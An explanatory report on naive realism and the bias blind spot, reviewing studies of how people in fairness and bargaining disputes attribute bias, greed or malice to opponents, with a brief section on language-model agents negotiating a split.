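# Naive realism and attributing bad faith in disputes about fairness

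## What are naive realism and the attribution of bad faith?

Naive realism, in social psychology, is the conviction that one's own view reflects objective reality and that reasonable people will share it. Most people hold this conviction most of the time, so they need a way to explain why others disagree. One way is to attribute bad faith, which means explaining another person's claim by dishonesty, greed or a wish to harm instead of by a sincerely held view. Both occur in disputes about fair shares, where two honest parties can each take the other for an exploiter.

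Suppose two people, A and B, earn 100 together, and A did 70 per cent of the work. A thinks a fair split gives 70 to A and 30 to B. B thinks each should get 50. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. They agree on how much they earned and how much of the work each did, but disagree about who should get 20 of the 100. Either split would leave both better off than no deal.

Each claim favours the person who makes it, which is grounds for some suspicion, because self-interest biases people's sense of fairness. But each claim also follows a principle that many people with no stake accept. Piece rates, for example, pay workers in proportion to what they produce. Under British partnership law, partners share profits equally, whatever each of them put in, unless they have agreed otherwise.

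A *fairness view* is a principle that someone holds about how to divide gains or burdens, such as equally or in proportion to work. A and B hold different fairness views. Their conflict is a *normative disagreement*, in which the parties follow different but defensible principles for choosing among outcomes that would benefit them both.

### The three tenets

The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward set out the theory of naive realism in 1996 as three beliefs, phrased in the first person. In substance they are these:

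1. I see issues and events as they are, and my attitudes follow from a fairly dispassionate look at the evidence.
2. Other rational people will generally agree with me, provided that they have the same information and have thought about it with an open mind.
3. Anyone who does not agree has seen different information, or is too lazy or irrational to reason from it properly, or is biased by ideology, self-interest or some other distorting influence.

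*What We Talk About When We Talk About Ideology* (Lammon, 2009), a law review article on why scholars see judges as partisan, reproduces a full version of the tenets that Emily Pronin, Carolyn Puccio and Ross published in 2002. In that version, the missing-information explanation includes the hope that if the other party is reasonable and has merely seen different evidence, pooling the evidence should bring agreement.

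People tend to try that explanation first. According to Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003) in *Naïve Realism and Affirmative Action*, naive realists at first expect opponents to agree once they learn the facts, and attribute their view to ideology or self-interest if they have seen the facts and still disagree. A would soon stop expecting the facts to persuade B, because B already knows that A did 70 per cent of the work. Since A thinks the facts require a 70/30 split, A concludes that something must be wrong with B. B has reminded A that they were partners, and draws the same conclusion about A.

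In 1949, before the theory was developed, Gustav Ichheiser wrote that when people are puzzled that others see the world differently, they declare that "some basic intellectual and moral defect" keeps the others from seeing things as they really are. *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995) opens with this passage. Ichheiser did not separate the intellectual defect from the moral one. Ross and Ward's tenets mostly keep the intellectual defect, which affects what the theory can explain about accusations of bad faith.

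Robinson and colleagues argue that naive realism persists even after people discover that others interpret events differently. Partisans may recognize the difference but attribute it to the effect of ideology or self-interest on the other side, while exempting themselves. So A can accept that B really does see 50/50 as fair and still think that B's view is distorted and A's own is accurate. The tendency to detect bias in others while denying it in oneself is called the *bias blind spot*.

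People also don't reliably notice when they lack information themselves. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 Americans whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and only one side's arguments, yet they rated their information as just as adequate as the control group did and were somewhat more confident in their recommendations (0.71 against 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1). Compared with the control group, participants recommended merging 33 percentage points more often if they had read only the arguments for it, and 32 points less often if they had read only the arguments against. In all the groups, participants expected most other people to choose as they had. The experiment involved no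 opponent and no money, so it did not test accusations of greed. But it suggests that A could be unaware of something relevant, such as B having turned down other work to take part, without sensing that anything is missing.

In the philosophy of perception, "naive realism" means something else: a theory of what seeing and hearing consist in. Byrne and Green (2023), in *Whither naïve realism?*, describe its core claim as that conscious perception is a direct acquaintance with things, not a mental representation of them. On this view, someone who sees a red tomato is directly acquainted with the tomato itself. Bertrand Russell's older usage, "the doctrine that things are what they seem", is closer to the psychologists' sense. But the philosophical theory is a claim about perception that might be true, while the psychological term refers to a conviction that people have, about fair pay as much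 as about tomatoes. This report uses the term only in the psychological sense.

### What A can make of B's claim

When B asks for 50, A has at least six explanations to choose from.

| Explanation | What A would be supposing | Does B believe that 50/50 is fair? | Among Ross and Ward's sources of disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | B does not know how much of the work A did | Yes, for now | Yes |
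| Poor reasoning | B knows the figures but has not thought through what follows from them | Yes | Yes |
| Unnoticed bias | B's stake in the outcome has bent B's sense of fairness without B noticing | Yes | Yes |
| Conscious greed | B knows that 70/30 is fair and wants the extra 20 anyway | No | No |
| A wish to harm | B wants A to come off worse | No, or B does not care | No |
| A different sincere principle | B has the facts, has thought about them and holds that partners share equally | Yes | No |

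The column about B's belief separates two kinds of claim. A *sincere claim* is a demand that the person making it believes is fair, even if self-interest has shaped the belief. A *strategic claim* is a demand that someone presents as fair without believing that it is. If A says that B's judgement is distorted, A is making a *bias attribution*, which does not accuse B of lying. If A says that B knows the demand is unfair but presents it as fair anyway, A is making a bad-faith attribution.

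Ordinary language blurs self-interest and greed, probably because "selfish" can describe both. Ross and Ward list self-interest as an influence on judgement. In that case, B looks at the same facts as A but, because of what B stands to gain, honestly concludes that 50/50 is fair. A greedy B concludes that 70/30 is fair but keeps quiet about it and asks for 50/50. B makes the same demand and stands to gain the same amount in both cases.

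The wider theory does leave some room for judgements of character. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, write that someone who meets a divergent response will infer that its source lies in the other person, either in a trait, such as selfishness or aggressiveness, or in the biased "lenses" through which that person views the matter. Pronin and colleagues expect bias to be the favoured explanation in social and political disputes. But even the judgement that B is selfish leaves open whether B believes the claim, because selfish people can think themselves entitled.

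Ross and Ward's list also leaves out the possibility that the other person sincerely holds a different principle. The list records how disagreement looks to someone who is sure of seeing things as they are, and such a person sees no room for a second reasonable answer. If A believes fairness requires a 70/30 split, then "B has thought about it and reasonably prefers equal shares" sounds to A like a contradiction. But as Lammon points out, two rational and dispassionate observers can perceive the same thing differently and so come to different judgements, each sincerely taking their own to be the only reasonable one. In Lammon's account, they are judging two different objects.

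That diagnosis fits some disputes over shares but not all. It fits when A sees the 100 as the product of so many hours and B sees it as the proceeds of a joint venture. But A and B could describe their work in exactly the same words and still disagree, because facts about who did what do not settle how to divide the result. They also need a principle for dividing it, which they can't get by pooling information.

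### From "biased" to "malicious"

Naive realism leads A to think only that B is uninformed, muddled or biased. A must make a further assumption to conclude that B is cheating A or wants to hurt A, and researchers who write about naive realism do not always say where that assumption enters. *Political polarization* (2023), a paper on the tendency to credit other people with one's own knowledge, suggests that opponents "take on a malicious hue" when people overlook that the two sides may know different things. Yet the explanations it lists are opposing values, ideology, self-interest, laziness, lack of intelligence and irrationality, hardly any of which is malice. Robinson and colleagues mention doubt about the other side's sincerity among the consequences that earlier students of conflict had noted, but they asked partisans how much each side's views had been shaped by evidence and how much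 by ideology.

Both sorts of attribution appear in the debate over affirmative action, which is largely about fairness. According to Sherman and colleagues, opponents of the policy attribute its supporters' position to knee-jerk liberalism or group interest, while supporters attribute the opponents' position to racism or a desire to keep an advantage. Reflex or group loyalty can distort a sincere view, but someone acting to keep an advantage may know that their public arguments are a cover.

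There is direct evidence that people keep the two judgements separate, at least in politics. In *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022) asked 481 American liberals and conservatives how many members of each camp fitted twelve unflattering descriptions, on a scale from 1 (almost no one) to 7 (almost everyone). Six descriptions concerned intelligence and reasoning, such as "irrational" and "can't be reasoned with". The other six concerned morality, such as "have bad intentions" and "willing to harm others". For the opposing camp, a statistical model with two separate factors fitted the answers much better than a model with a single factor of general dislike. The average rating was 4.44 for unintelligence and 3.67 for immorality, and both liberals and conservatives rated their opponents higher on unintelligence.

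So a person can think an opponent irrational without thinking them wicked, and on average people are more willing to call opponents irrational. However, 3.67 is still not a favorable score, and these were ratings of large political groups. B is one person who stands to gain 20 units from A's concession, and such an obvious stake may make greed a more natural guess than stupidity.

Researchers can use money games to ask about malice on its own. In *Experimentally induced social threat increases paranoid thinking* (2018), participants played with "dictators", players who decide alone how to split a sum, and then rated how far their partner had meant them harm. They attributed more harmful intent to partners who were unfair, had higher status or belonged to the political out-group. Participants who were more prone to paranoia gave higher ratings whoever their partner was. Participants thus treated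 an unfair split as some evidence of ill will, but their ratings also depended on who had made the split and who was judging it. The game differs from the dispute between A and B because a dictator makes no argument about fairness, while A has to decide whether to believe the one B makes.

B would obviously gain from a 50/50 split, but that is very little evidence of B's motive, because B would gain whether B is greedy, is unknowingly biased, or has believed in equal shares since childhood. To conclude that the claim is strategic, A would need evidence that greed explains and sincerity does not, such as a message in which B tells a friend that 70/30 would be fair. To conclude that B wants to harm A, A would need different evidence, such as B turning down a good offer. A greedy B would have no reason to do that, while a B who wants A to suffer might accept less money to make it happen.

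The conclusion matters because A may retaliate. *Retaliation* means accepting a loss, or withholding cooperation, to harm someone in return for a perceived wrong. If A rejects 50/50 to punish B, A gives up 50 to take 50 away from B. If B rejects 70/30 to punish A, B gives up 30 and A loses 70. A refusal is not always retaliation, since A may be holding out for a better offer or may be unwilling on principle to accept an unfair split. These refusals look alike to B, who now has the same problem interpreting A's behavior that A had interpreting B's.

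### When software makes the claim

A and B might each use a *language-model agent* to settle the division of the 100 instead of negotiating in person. A language model is a program that produces text after being trained on a very large amount of it. A language-model agent is an AI system built on such a model that takes actions over several steps, such as reading an offer, answering it and making a counter-offer.

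The two agents could easily start with different views of what is fair. A's agent has A's account of the work, and B's agent has B's account of the partnership. Different companies may have trained the underlying models, so the models may handle questions about fair division differently. An instruction like "get me a fair deal" also doesn't specify a principle of fairness, so the agent has to choose one. One agent then opens with 70/30 and the other with 50/50, although nobody has lied or told either agent to take advantage.

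Each agent receives a demand with a justification attached, much as A and B would, but the demand has more possible sources. It may reflect the other person's sincere belief or an instruction to bluff. The model may also have supplied the principle itself because its user never mentioned one, in which case the user might be content with the other split.

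## Do people see those who disagree with them as biased or selfish?

People tend to think those who disagree with them, whether about politics or about how well somebody did a job, are more biased than they are themselves. They sometimes suspect selfishness or hatred too, but the evidence is strongest for bias. Most of these studies can't show whether people take an opponent's claim to be sincere or strategic, because researchers have rarely asked participants about this.

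### Ideology and evidence

Robinson and colleagues ran two studies at Stanford University. In the summer of 1989, when the US Supreme Court had abortion cases pending, they recruited 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life students, mostly through campus groups that campaigned on the issue. The students read six accounts of women who decided to have an abortion. Three were meant to attract sympathy (one woman had been raped) and three to attract less (one was worried about her career). The students rated their own sympathy for each woman and then guessed how typical students on each side would answer.

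Pro-choice students felt more sympathy than pro-life students, by 2.0 points on average, but they expected a gap of 3.3 points, and pro-life students expected one of 3.7. (The printed averages for the two groups, 6.1 and 4.3, differ by only 1.8, but the gaps for the two kinds of story, 1.1 and 2.9, average 2.0.) Pro-life students also underestimated how sympathetic their own side was, while pro-choice students overestimated how sympathetic theirs was.

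A second questionnaire, which 66 pro-choice and 22 pro-life psychology students answered, produced an exception. 57 per cent of the pro-life students and 12 per cent of the pro-choice students thought that families would adopt most unwanted babies if the law restricted abortion. Both sides expected a slightly smaller gap. So people in these studies exaggerated most disagreements, but not all of them.

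The other study concerned the 1986 killing of Michael Griffith, a young Black man. A group of white men chased him through the Howard Beach neighbourhood of New York, and a car hit him as he fled. Robinson and colleagues gave 23 liberal, 20 conservative and 16 politically neutral students a summary of the case and asked how strongly they believed statements about it. Some statements reflected badly on the pursuers, such as that they had deliberately driven Griffith into the traffic, and others reflected badly on Griffith, such as that he had taken cocaine that night. The researchers scored each student's answers from 0 (most hostile to Griffith) to 100 (most hostile to the pursuers).

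Liberals averaged 63 and conservatives 54, a gap of 9 points. Liberals and conservatives both expected a gap of about 36, and the neutral students expected 41. All three groups were especially wrong about conservatives. Each group, including the conservatives themselves, expected the average conservative to be more hostile to Griffith than any of the 20 conservatives actually was.

In both studies the students also rated how much politics had influenced their own views, their side's views and the other side's views. Higher numbers mean more influence.

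| Who gave the rating | Influence on self | On own side | On the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-choice students | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Pro-life students | 2.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Liberals | 4.2 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Conservatives | 3.7 | 5.4 | 5.7 |

All four groups thought politics had influenced them least and their opponents most. But in every row, the gap between "self" and "own side" is bigger than the gap between "own side" and "the other side", so these students mainly exempted themselves and exempted their allies only slightly. The neutral students, who had no opponents here, rated liberals 5.5 and conservatives 5.6. If that carries over to disputes about money, a bystander might think A and B about equally biased, while A and B would each agree with the bystander only about the other.

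Students on both sides in the abortion study said that general philosophical beliefs had influenced their views most, with ratings of 5.8 and 5.6 out of 7, but they were reluctant to call their own influences political. Similarly, A might describe the 70/30 split as a principle and B's 50/50 split as a bargaining position.

In these studies, the students attributed bias to each other. One part of the Howard Beach study relates more closely to honesty. Students predicted how much liberals and conservatives would say ideology had influenced them, and how much it really had. They thought the real influence was greater than partisans would admit. However, people can fail to admit an influence because they are hiding it or because they are unaware of it, and the questionnaire did not distinguish between the two.

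Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that some students may have pictured the most stereotypical liberal or conservative instead of the average one. Picturing stereotypes probably doesn't explain the whole result, because even self-described extreme liberals scored no higher than milder ones (62.6 against 63.5).

*Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict* (Chambers, Baron and Inman, 2006) reports the same exaggeration among partisans on abortion and on politics in general. Partisans overstated their differences more on the values central to their own side than on those central to the other side. By analogy, A would tend to underestimate how much B cares about rewarding work, which is A's own concern, and would be less wrong about how much B cares about partnership.

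### Why people overlook the same bias in themselves

Pronin, Gilovich and Ross attribute the bias blind spot partly to naive realism and partly to the kind of evidence people use to check for bias.

Suppose A wonders whether the prospect of an extra 20 has affected A's judgement. A looks inward and finds reasons: the late nights, the work B never saw, and the general rule that effort should be rewarded. A finds no feeling of having been swayed by money, but most biases operate outside awareness, so A would have found none even if the money had decided A's view. When B reports the same result, A is not much reassured. A can't inspect B's thoughts, so A relies on a general theory that people want money and tend to believe what suits them. The theory fits A as well as it fits B, but A doesn't think to apply it to both. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross call this misplaced faith in one's own self-examination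 the *introspection illusion*.

They tested the idea by describing a bias to Harvard students and asking some how prone they were to it and others how prone the average Harvard student was. Those who rated themselves said they had mostly tried to find signs of it in their own thoughts. Those who rated the average student said they had relied more on theories of how people behave. In a follow-up, students said that introspection would be the better method for judging themselves, but that general theories would be better for *other* students judging *themselves*. Those other students would also have had full access to their own thoughts, so the participants evidently trusted their own introspection more than other people's.

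Checking themselves for bias can even make people think they are less biased. In an experiment that Pronin, Gilovich and Ross describe, some participants rated themselves against their peers on various traits, which usually leads people to rate themselves too highly. Others only imagined doing so. Those who actually made the ratings thought themselves less prone to self-flattery, even when they had just flattered themselves.

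Pronin, Gilovich and Ross accept that vanity is part of the reason people see more bias in others than in themselves. But people readily admit to some faults that introspection can detect, such as procrastinating or dreading public speaking. Vanity alone also wouldn't explain why the gap between self and others was small for biases that leave conscious traces and large for those that don't.

In a survey at San Francisco airport, travellers rated themselves less biased, on average, than the other people flying from the airport that day. They could not all have been less biased than their group's average. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothesis that people who show the blind spot most strongly are less biased than others. That may be true of some individuals, but it can't account for the survey result.

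The theory also implies that people should see more bias in those who disagree with them than in those who agree. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, researchers offered participants five positions on US policy toward Afghanistan, from all-out war on terrorism to relying entirely on diplomacy. Participants thought that logic and knowledge had shaped their own position, and that wishful thinking and rigid ideology had shaped the position they liked least much more than their own. They judged other people who held their exact position as favorably as they judged themselves. The Stanford partisans had judged their own side less favorably than themselves, perhaps because "liberal" and "conservative" cover many people with whom one disagrees about something.

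In another study that Pronin, Gilovich and Ross report, Stanford students read a fellow student's anonymous opinions on ten issues and judged what those opinions were based on. The more a reader disagreed with the writer, the fewer good reasons the reader thought the writer had (a correlation of −0.58). Disagreement was much more weakly correlated with how much bias the reader saw (0.18). So people may think that someone who disagrees with them has no good argument without having much of an explanation for that person's error.

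Recent work suggests that liking someone affects how biased we think they are as much as access to their thoughts does. In Walker and colleagues' *Everyone I Don't Like Is Biased* (2026), participants thought themselves considerably less biased than the average respondent and than someone they knew and disliked, but no less biased than someone they knew and liked. Democrats and Republicans rated themselves somewhat less biased than members of their own party and much less biased than members of the other. Introspection alone doesn't easily explain these results, because people have no more access to the thoughts of someone they like than to those of someone they dislike. Friends probably agree with each other more often, which may explain part of the difference.

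### Selfish motives

Glenn Reeder and colleagues (2005) asked about motives directly, mostly in connection with the Iraq war. According to the abstract, reproduced in Bakadesuyo's *Are people who disagree with you inherently evil?*, people who opposed the war saw more selfish motives behind it than its supporters did. Participants in another of the studies showed the same bias when they rated ordinary citizens' motives for their attitudes to the war. According to a news report quoted in Overcoming Bias' *None Evil or All Evil?*, supporters and opponents alike thought that ethics and principle motivated those who agreed with them and that narrow self-interest motivated those who didn't.

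Seeing opponents as selfish is a harsher judgement than the one Robinson and colleagues measured, because an ideologue may be wrong for unselfish reasons. Reeder told the reporter that people find it hard to accept that those who differ from them "come to their conclusions in good faith". But a citizen who supported a war because it would make petrol cheaper might still be convinced that the war was just, so the ratings don't show whether anyone suspected deceit.

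In their fourth study, Reeder and colleagues looked at other issues, including abortion and gay marriage, and found the bias mainly among people who were highly involved in the issue. This limits how far the result applies to disagreements in general, but it may make it more relevant to a dispute like the one between A and B, who both did the work and will both lose money if they give way. However, having money at risk is different from being committed to a cause, and we can only guess whether it has the same effect.

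### Hatred and wounded pride

In a separate line of research on malice, Adam Waytz and colleagues in 2014 described motive attribution asymmetry, in which each side in a conflict thinks it is motivated by love for its own members and the other side by hatred. Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, replicated the finding with two samples of American Democrats and Republicans, 635 people in 2018 and 641 in 2019. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much either their own party or the other one was motivated in a conflict by empathy, compassion and kindness toward its own members, and how much by dislike, hatred and disdain for its opponents.

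At an average level of perceived threat, the love score minus the hate score was about 2.8 points lower for the other party than for the participant's own party in the first sample, and about 2.5 points lower in the second. The asymmetry remained when 500 people from the second sample answered again three months later.

Hughes and Stewart also measured how threatened participants felt by the other party, for instance by its hold on positions of power. Those who felt more threatened attributed worse motives to the other party, but they did not see their own party's motives as any better or worse. The researchers did not manipulate the feeling of threat, so feeling threatened may have led people to suspect hatred, or the reverse.

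A party can hate its opponents and still believe everything in its own programme, so even a high rating for hatred is not an accusation of lying.

Partisans readily see hatred in each other, which is compatible with the finding by Hartman and colleagues, described in the previous section, that they think each other stupid more than evil. Hartman and colleagues compared two faults in the same people, while Hughes and Stewart compared the same motives in two parties. People can attribute more hatred to their opponents than to their own side and still think those opponents more stupid than hateful.

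The ranking of unintelligence above immorality has held up fairly well. When Hartman and colleagues repeated their survey with 633 Democrats and Republicans from a sample meant to represent the country, participants rated the other party an average of 4.35 for unintelligence and 3.98 for immorality, a gap about half the size of the one in their first study. A Pew poll found the reverse order: 55 per cent of Republicans called Democrats more immoral than the average American, while 36 per cent called them more unintelligent. Democrats' answers about Republicans followed the same pattern. Hartman and colleagues suspect that Pew's wording explains the difference, because it is unclear whom people imagine as the average American when about half of Americans belong to the other camp. The tendency to rate opponents as more unintelligent than immoral is modest and seems to depend on how the question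 is worded.

People also make assumptions about how their opponents feel. In four preregistered studies (the researchers committed to a plan before collecting data) with 1,707 participants, Dorison and Minson (2022), in *You can't handle the truth!*, found that people in a disagreement overestimated how much the other person felt their identity was threatened. Participants who assumed more threat were also more confident of persuading the other person, and naive realism statistically accounted for the overestimate. Feeling threatened is neither selfish nor malicious, but assuming that B feels this way gives A another reason to dismiss B's argument. A can treat it as the defense of a wounded ego, without asking whether partners should share equally.

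People also misjudge what their opponents want from a conversation. Collins, Dorison and colleagues (2022) found in *Underestimating Counterparts' Learning Goals Impairs Conflictual Conversations* that people underestimated how willing their opponents were to learn about their views, and that those who thought their opponents unwilling also thought worse of them as people. Mistakes about what opponents believe can also make people think worse of them. According to *Partisan Animosity as Blame* (2026), a review of research on party hostility, Democrats and Republicans each overestimate how many of the other party would accept political violence, and so conclude that its members are violent and callous.

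### Beyond American students and politics

Many of the early participants were undergraduates at Stanford or Harvard, who may well be more confident of their own objectivity than most people. This objection has some force against the study by Robinson and colleagues, where most of the political groups had only 20 to 27 members, but it is much weaker against the bias blind spot, which also appeared in the airport travellers and in children. *Developing the Bias Blind Spot* (Elashi and Mills, 2015) found that 88 children aged 7 to 10 thought themselves less likely than other children to act in biased ways. The gap was sometimes larger among the older children, mainly because they were more suspicious of others rather than because they thought better of themselves.

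In *Bias in bias recognition* (2020), people thought that existing opinions swayed others more than themselves, and this held regardless of age, gender, ethnicity and education. The review *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* reports that this blind spot appears across cultures and among people making serious decisions in medicine, law and investing.

The evidence on motives such as selfishness and hatred is narrower. It comes largely from American politics, although Collins and colleagues also studied the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Hartman and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to partisans elsewhere. American parties have long disliked each other, while two business partners who have got on well until now may start from a much kinder view of each other.

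Findings about abortion or war may also not apply to a dispute over money, because political opponents rarely meet and each stands for a whole camp. A few experiments come closer to the dispute between A and B, and Pronin, Gilovich and Ross summarize several of them. In one, pairs of participants took a supposed test of social intelligence and received false scores, one high and one low. Those with high scores thought the test fairly valid, and those with low scores thought it worthless. Each participant then read about the self-serving bias and considered whether it might have affected either of them. Participants were more inclined to see the bias in their partner's verdict than in their own. No money was at stake, but as in the 70/30 dispute, two people disagreed about the same question and each gave the answer that favoured them.

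Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich (1999) asked participants to divide responsibility for something they had produced with a partner and to predict how the partner would divide it. Participants expected their partners to be more self-serving than the partners turned out to be, which Kruger and Gilovich call *naive cynicism*. Participants also expected a neutral third party to agree with them more than with their partner. Of these experiments, this one is closest to A and B's quarrel over who deserves what. Participants suspected their partners before any quarrel, when they had not yet seen what their partners would claim.

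People also expect self-interest when there is no dispute. They overestimate how much payment affects other people's willingness to give blood, and workers think pay matters more to their colleagues than to themselves. But they are not always too cynical. In one study, participants correctly predicted that self-interest would affect how many flowers other students bought for a charity, but failed to predict that it would affect them just as much.

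Only one of these studies, an experiment on buying and selling by Leaf Van Boven, David Dunning and George Loewenstein (2000), had participants judge greed by name. It relied on the *endowment effect*, the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it, which leads sellers to honestly think an object is worth more than buyers do. According to Pronin, Gilovich and Ross's summary, participants failed to recognize the effect in themselves or in the other party, attributed the other party's price to greed, and expected a neutral person to share their own valuation. A sincere difference thus led to an accusation of greed, over prices instead of politics. But a greedy price is not necessarily dishonest, because everyone knows that sellers ask for what they hope to get. B, however, has told A that 50/50 is *fair*, and a greedy B would be lying about that.

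## Why do disputes over fair shares invite suspicion?

Disputes over fair shares invite suspicion because more than one principle usually applies, and each party tends to settle on the one that gives it a larger share. Each party then assumes a neutral person would choose the same principle, so the other side's demand looks like an attempt to take more than is fair. Bargaining experiments support most of this sequence, but the last step, from seeing a demand as unfair to suspecting the motive behind it, rests more on argument than on measurement.

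### How one dispute gets two fair answers

In 1982 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan showed that changing one player's prize can give a bargaining problem a second fair answer. They had pairs of people bargain over 100 lottery tickets, each worth a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize. When both players' prizes were $20, the obvious solution was 50 tickets each. Bargaining theorists call such a conspicuous solution a *focal point*. When one player could win $20 and the other only $5, giving 20 tickets to the $20 player and 80 to the $5 player became a second focal point. An even split gives the players equal chances but expected winnings of $10 and $2.50, while the 20/80 split gives them equal expected winnings of $4 each.

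*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) describes how the $20 players argued for a 50/50 split and the $5 players for 20/80, which would give both players equal expected winnings. Pairs reached a deal less often when the $5 player knew both prizes, because only then could that player argue for equal expected winnings.

Everyday disputes can have more than two answers. *Flawed Thinking* (2005), a law review article on negotiators' biases, borrows an example from Leigh Thompson about three people sharing a restaurant bill. One ordered an expensive main course and bottle of wine, another had two cheap side dishes, and the third is a poor graduate student. They could split the bill equally, pay for what they ordered, or pay according to their means, and each can name a principle that would lower their own share.

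People tend to favor whichever of these principles benefits them. In 1979 David Messick and Keith Sentis asked participants to suppose that someone had earned $25 for 7 hours of work, and to say what another person should get for 10 hours of the same work. Equal hourly pay would be $35.71, and equal total pay would be $25. Participants who imagined that they had worked the 10 hours said $35.24 on average, almost exactly equal hourly pay. Those who imagined that they had worked the 7 hours said $30.29, about halfway between the two principles. A and B disagree over the same choice between principles.

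In a 1974 experiment by Eddy Van Avermaet, participants filled in questionnaires and then divided a real $7 with someone they believed had done the same kind of task. Participants who had worked longer and completed more than the other person kept $4.68. Those who had done less on both counts kept $3.33, close to half. Participants therefore took extra when they had done more work, but shared roughly equally when they had done less. However, Van Avermaet did not tell anyone to take a *fair* share, so some participants may simply have wanted the money.

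### Why each side takes its own answer for the neutral one

In their first experiment, Thompson and Loewenstein had 21 pairs of business students bargain over wages at a small steel firm, with one student acting for the union and the other for management. Both read the same five-page description. Before bargaining, each student privately wrote down a fair wage "from the vantage point of a neutral third party". They could not talk; on each "day" of bargaining, they exchanged slips with a wage written on them. If they had not agreed after two days, a strike began that cost both sides more the longer it lasted.

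The union students put the neutral wage at $10.61 on average, and the management students put it at $10.46. The average strike lasted 7.4 days. Strikes tended to last about 1.4 days longer for every extra 10 cents between the wages a pair considered fair.

Fifteen cents was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. Under the experiment's formulas, a 7.4-day strike cost the union about $640,000 and management about $1.56 million. Even a union that won the full 15 cents through such a strike would have ended up slightly worse off than if it had accepted management's figure at the start. The students' course grades depended on these imaginary dollars.

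Disagreement about the fair wage accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in strike length. On the same estimate, a pair who agreed exactly could still expect a strike of 5.4 days.

The students had little reason to inflate their "neutral" figures, since the other side would not see the figures and the grade did not depend on them. In a later experiment, reported in *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 49 pairs of business students play the two sides of a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed how much a judge, who had read them too, had awarded the plaintiff. A close guess earned money or marks. Even so, in the pairs that bargained without further instructions, plaintiffs guessed about $21,800 more than defendants on average.

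Babcock and colleagues asked the students in the other pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. That shrank the average difference to about $4,700, and only 4 per cent of these pairs failed to settle within half an hour, compared with 35 per cent of the pairs who weren't asked to make the list. One-sided thinking thus seems to cause deadlock as well as accompany it. Deadlock may be more common in real disputes than in this experiment, because *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2021) concludes that the tasks researchers use to study deadlock push negotiators toward agreement.

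Margaret Neale and Max Bazerman found similar evidence in a study of arbitration. The arbitrator had to choose one of the two sides' final offers, so the sides' chances of winning had to add up to 100 per cent, but the chances that the negotiators gave themselves added up to 136 per cent. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, report that the bias also appeared outside the laboratory, among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where it affected strikes.

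Sharing information does not necessarily help. In Thompson and Loewenstein's second experiment, 90 pairs bargained over teachers' salaries, and half of them read background information that a separate group had judged to be neutral. Participants on the teachers' side thought a salary of $25,273 was fair if they had read it and $25,122 if they had not. The school board side's view did not change significantly. Only 22 per cent of the pairs with the background information settled on the obvious midpoint of $25,000, compared with 43 per cent of the others.

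Memory may be part of the reason. Thompson and Loewenstein's participants later recalled more facts that favoured their own side than the other (4.2 against 3.5 on average), though they did not rate the facts on their own side as more important.

Thompson and Loewenstein conclude that even unbiased information can hinder a settlement. This slightly overstates their results, because the pairs with background information did not have longer strikes. But the experiment does suggest how two sides can go on disagreeing when neither can blame missing information, since both had the same facts and each could find support in them.

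### From an unfair demand to a suspect motive

So far, each side need only think that the other is asking for too much. *Flawed Thinking* describes the next step under the heading "Imputations of Evil". If we believe that fairness requires one outcome, then anyone who argues for another must be arguing for an unfair one, and we "all too often see malice or raw self-interest" behind it. This reasoning is incomplete, because people can argue for an unfair outcome while believing it is fair.

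Babcock and Loewenstein supply the missing premise that bargainers think the other side shares their standard of fairness. Suppose management in the steel firm believes that $10.46 is fair and that anyone who has read the case, including the union, can see this. The union holds out for more through a costly strike. Because management thinks the union already knows what is fair, it does not consider that the union may be trying to get what the union thinks is fair. Hard bargaining then looks like an attempt to exploit management. The union, starting from $10.61, reasons the same way about management. Kohnz (2006), in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, builds the same premise into a formal model, in which "naive" bargainers assume that the other side shares their standard of fairness.

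If management thought that the union had honestly talked itself into a higher figure, it would attribute the demand to bias rather than bad faith. Some bargainers do see the other side this way. In earlier research that Babcock and colleagues summarize, disputants who learned about the self-serving bias expected the other side to show it but seemed to think themselves immune. Learning about it did not make them less biased or more likely to settle. An innocent explanation for the other side's demand was therefore not enough to bring about agreement, perhaps because people who think their opponent is honestly mistaken still see no reason to accept a demand based on that mistake.

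Everyday language makes it easy to go from calling a demand unfair to calling the person who made it dishonest. In the Scientific American article *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, Loewenstein explains that people will often take a loss rather than accept what they see as an unfair payoff. The article paraphrases this as "we'd rather burn money than share with a cheater". Loewenstein had mentioned only an unfair payoff, which can happen without anyone cheating.

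Sincere bargainers may also look more exploitative than insincere ones. Dezsö and Loewenstein (2019), in *Self-Serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations*, draw on earlier work to distinguish two kinds of biased bargainer. One knows the division they call fair may not be objectively fair and will give ground to save the deal, while the other is convinced it is objectively fair and refuses to compromise. If stubbornness makes people suspicious, they will tend to suspect the sincere bargainer. Gaechter and Riedl similarly found that people's sense of entitlement affected their opening offers, their concessions and how long they bargained. An opponent who sees a high opening demand and slow concessions could easily attribute them to greed.

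Dezsö and Loewenstein's experiment shows how wrong such a suspicion could be. Pairs of participants labelled images, and a coin flip decided which of the two got paid. Both then answered quiz questions to earn money for a common pool, and bargained over how to divide it. Those who had lost the coin flip thought they deserved compensation from the pool, while the winners thought the past was irrelevant. These pairs deadlocked more often than pairs of a winner and a loser whose pay had depended on separate coin flips.

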